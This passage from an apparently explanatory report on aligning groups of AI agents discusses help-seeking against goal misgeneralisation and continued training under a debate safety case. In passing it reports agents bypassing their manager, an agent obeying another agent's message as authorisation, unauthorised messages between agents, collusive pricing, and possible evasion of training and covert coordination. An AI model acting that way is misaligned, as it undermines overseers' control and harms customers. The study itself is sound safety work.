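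The argument about hidden preferences is convincing for bargaining, but exploitation does not always depend on what others believe. A fraudster can try the same trick on everyone without knowing anything about its victims. Opus 4.8 was much easier to defraud than Opus 4.7, and may have lost useful caution along with the harmful habits. Developers would have to test separately whether an agent still detects fraud, refuses bad deals and deters repeated breaches. The argument about failed alignment is also of little use to a company that wants a trustworthy agent to negotiate for it today.

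### Asking for help

An agent could also stop and ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent. When it asked for help, an expert agent that had trained with the coin in random places chose the agent's next move. The study tested five ways of measuring the agent's uncertainty about its next action and a program for detecting unusual observations, running each method on 1,000 levels.

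Asking for help always improved the agent's performance, but the agent usually asked too late. When it used measures of uncertainty to decide when to ask, it rarely asked on reaching the coin and mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than using any of these measures and about as well as asking when it detected unusual observations, probably because random asking brought in the expert earlier.

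To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The first used the game screen, and had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and had it ask less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Both did much better than the practical methods, but the second apparently succeeded by having the agent ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not notice that the coin was in the wrong place, because training had taught it to ignore the coin.

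The experiment involved one learning agent and a helpful expert, so its relevance to groups can only be inferred. Breaches of cooperation may be easier to notice than a misplaced coin, because an agent that has never seen its partner overfish could follow a simple rule to ask for help before it first retaliates. But a new partner with bad intentions may look just like familiar partners until it acts.

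An agent can also lose out by waiting for an answer while others keep acting, which is why the two agents in the off-switch game bypass their manager. If agents' failures are correlated, many may ask for help at once, and a supervisor with time for a few requests a day could not handle 50 together. An agent may also accept an answer from the wrong source, as one did in the Hugging Face incident when it treated another agent's message as authorisation. Trinh and colleagues did not penalise the agent for using the supervisor's time, and nobody seems to have tested whether asking for help prevents goal misgeneralisation in a group of agents.

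### Training that continues after deployment

Developers could keep correcting an agent after deployment, in case new situations reveal a wrong goal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in a hypothetical argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company is safe. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human or a model that simulates human judgement decides who wins. Developers would first train the system on debates that reward honest answers. During deployment, they would keep putting its answers and actions through debate and retrain it at regular intervals.

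This works only if a few mistakes can't do great damage. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is of order ρk√T. Ignoring constant factors, if ρ = 0.01, k = 100 and T is a million, the total loss is at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. The average loss shrinks as T grows because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

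Running many copies weakens this guarantee. Buhl and colleagues note that developers would need an effective way to update several copies of a model. Suppose 100 copies each make a million decisions and are updated after every 100. If we count their decisions together, k becomes 10,000 and T becomes 100 million. The bound then allows a loss of about 0.01 per decision, which is the most a decision can lose, so it guarantees nothing. More frequent updates would help, but one wrong goal could still affect every copy before the first correction.

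Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch currently supports a strong argument for safety. One major gap is that they don't yet know how to rule out a system avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. In high-stakes uses, even a few errors could be disastrous, so correction would come too late. Their plan also uses a second copy of the system to advise the researchers, and they say developers would need a further argument that the two copies together pose no additional risk, such as covert coordination.

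Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, warn that continued training can gradually overwrite aligned behaviour even as it improves useful skills. They recommend methods that protect what a model has learned about safety, since most existing techniques try only to preserve its abilities in general. The danger may be greater when a model trains alongside other agents, because their behaviour supplies part of its training data and a rival could shape that data deliberately.

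Two cases described earlier give some evidence of how continued learning affects groups of agents. It helped pricing algorithms restore high profits with new partners, at customers' expense, and it reinforced the unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents. Further training moves agents towards whatever the training signal rewards in their current situations, so it can correct a wrong goal only if the signal penalises the behaviour that goal produces.
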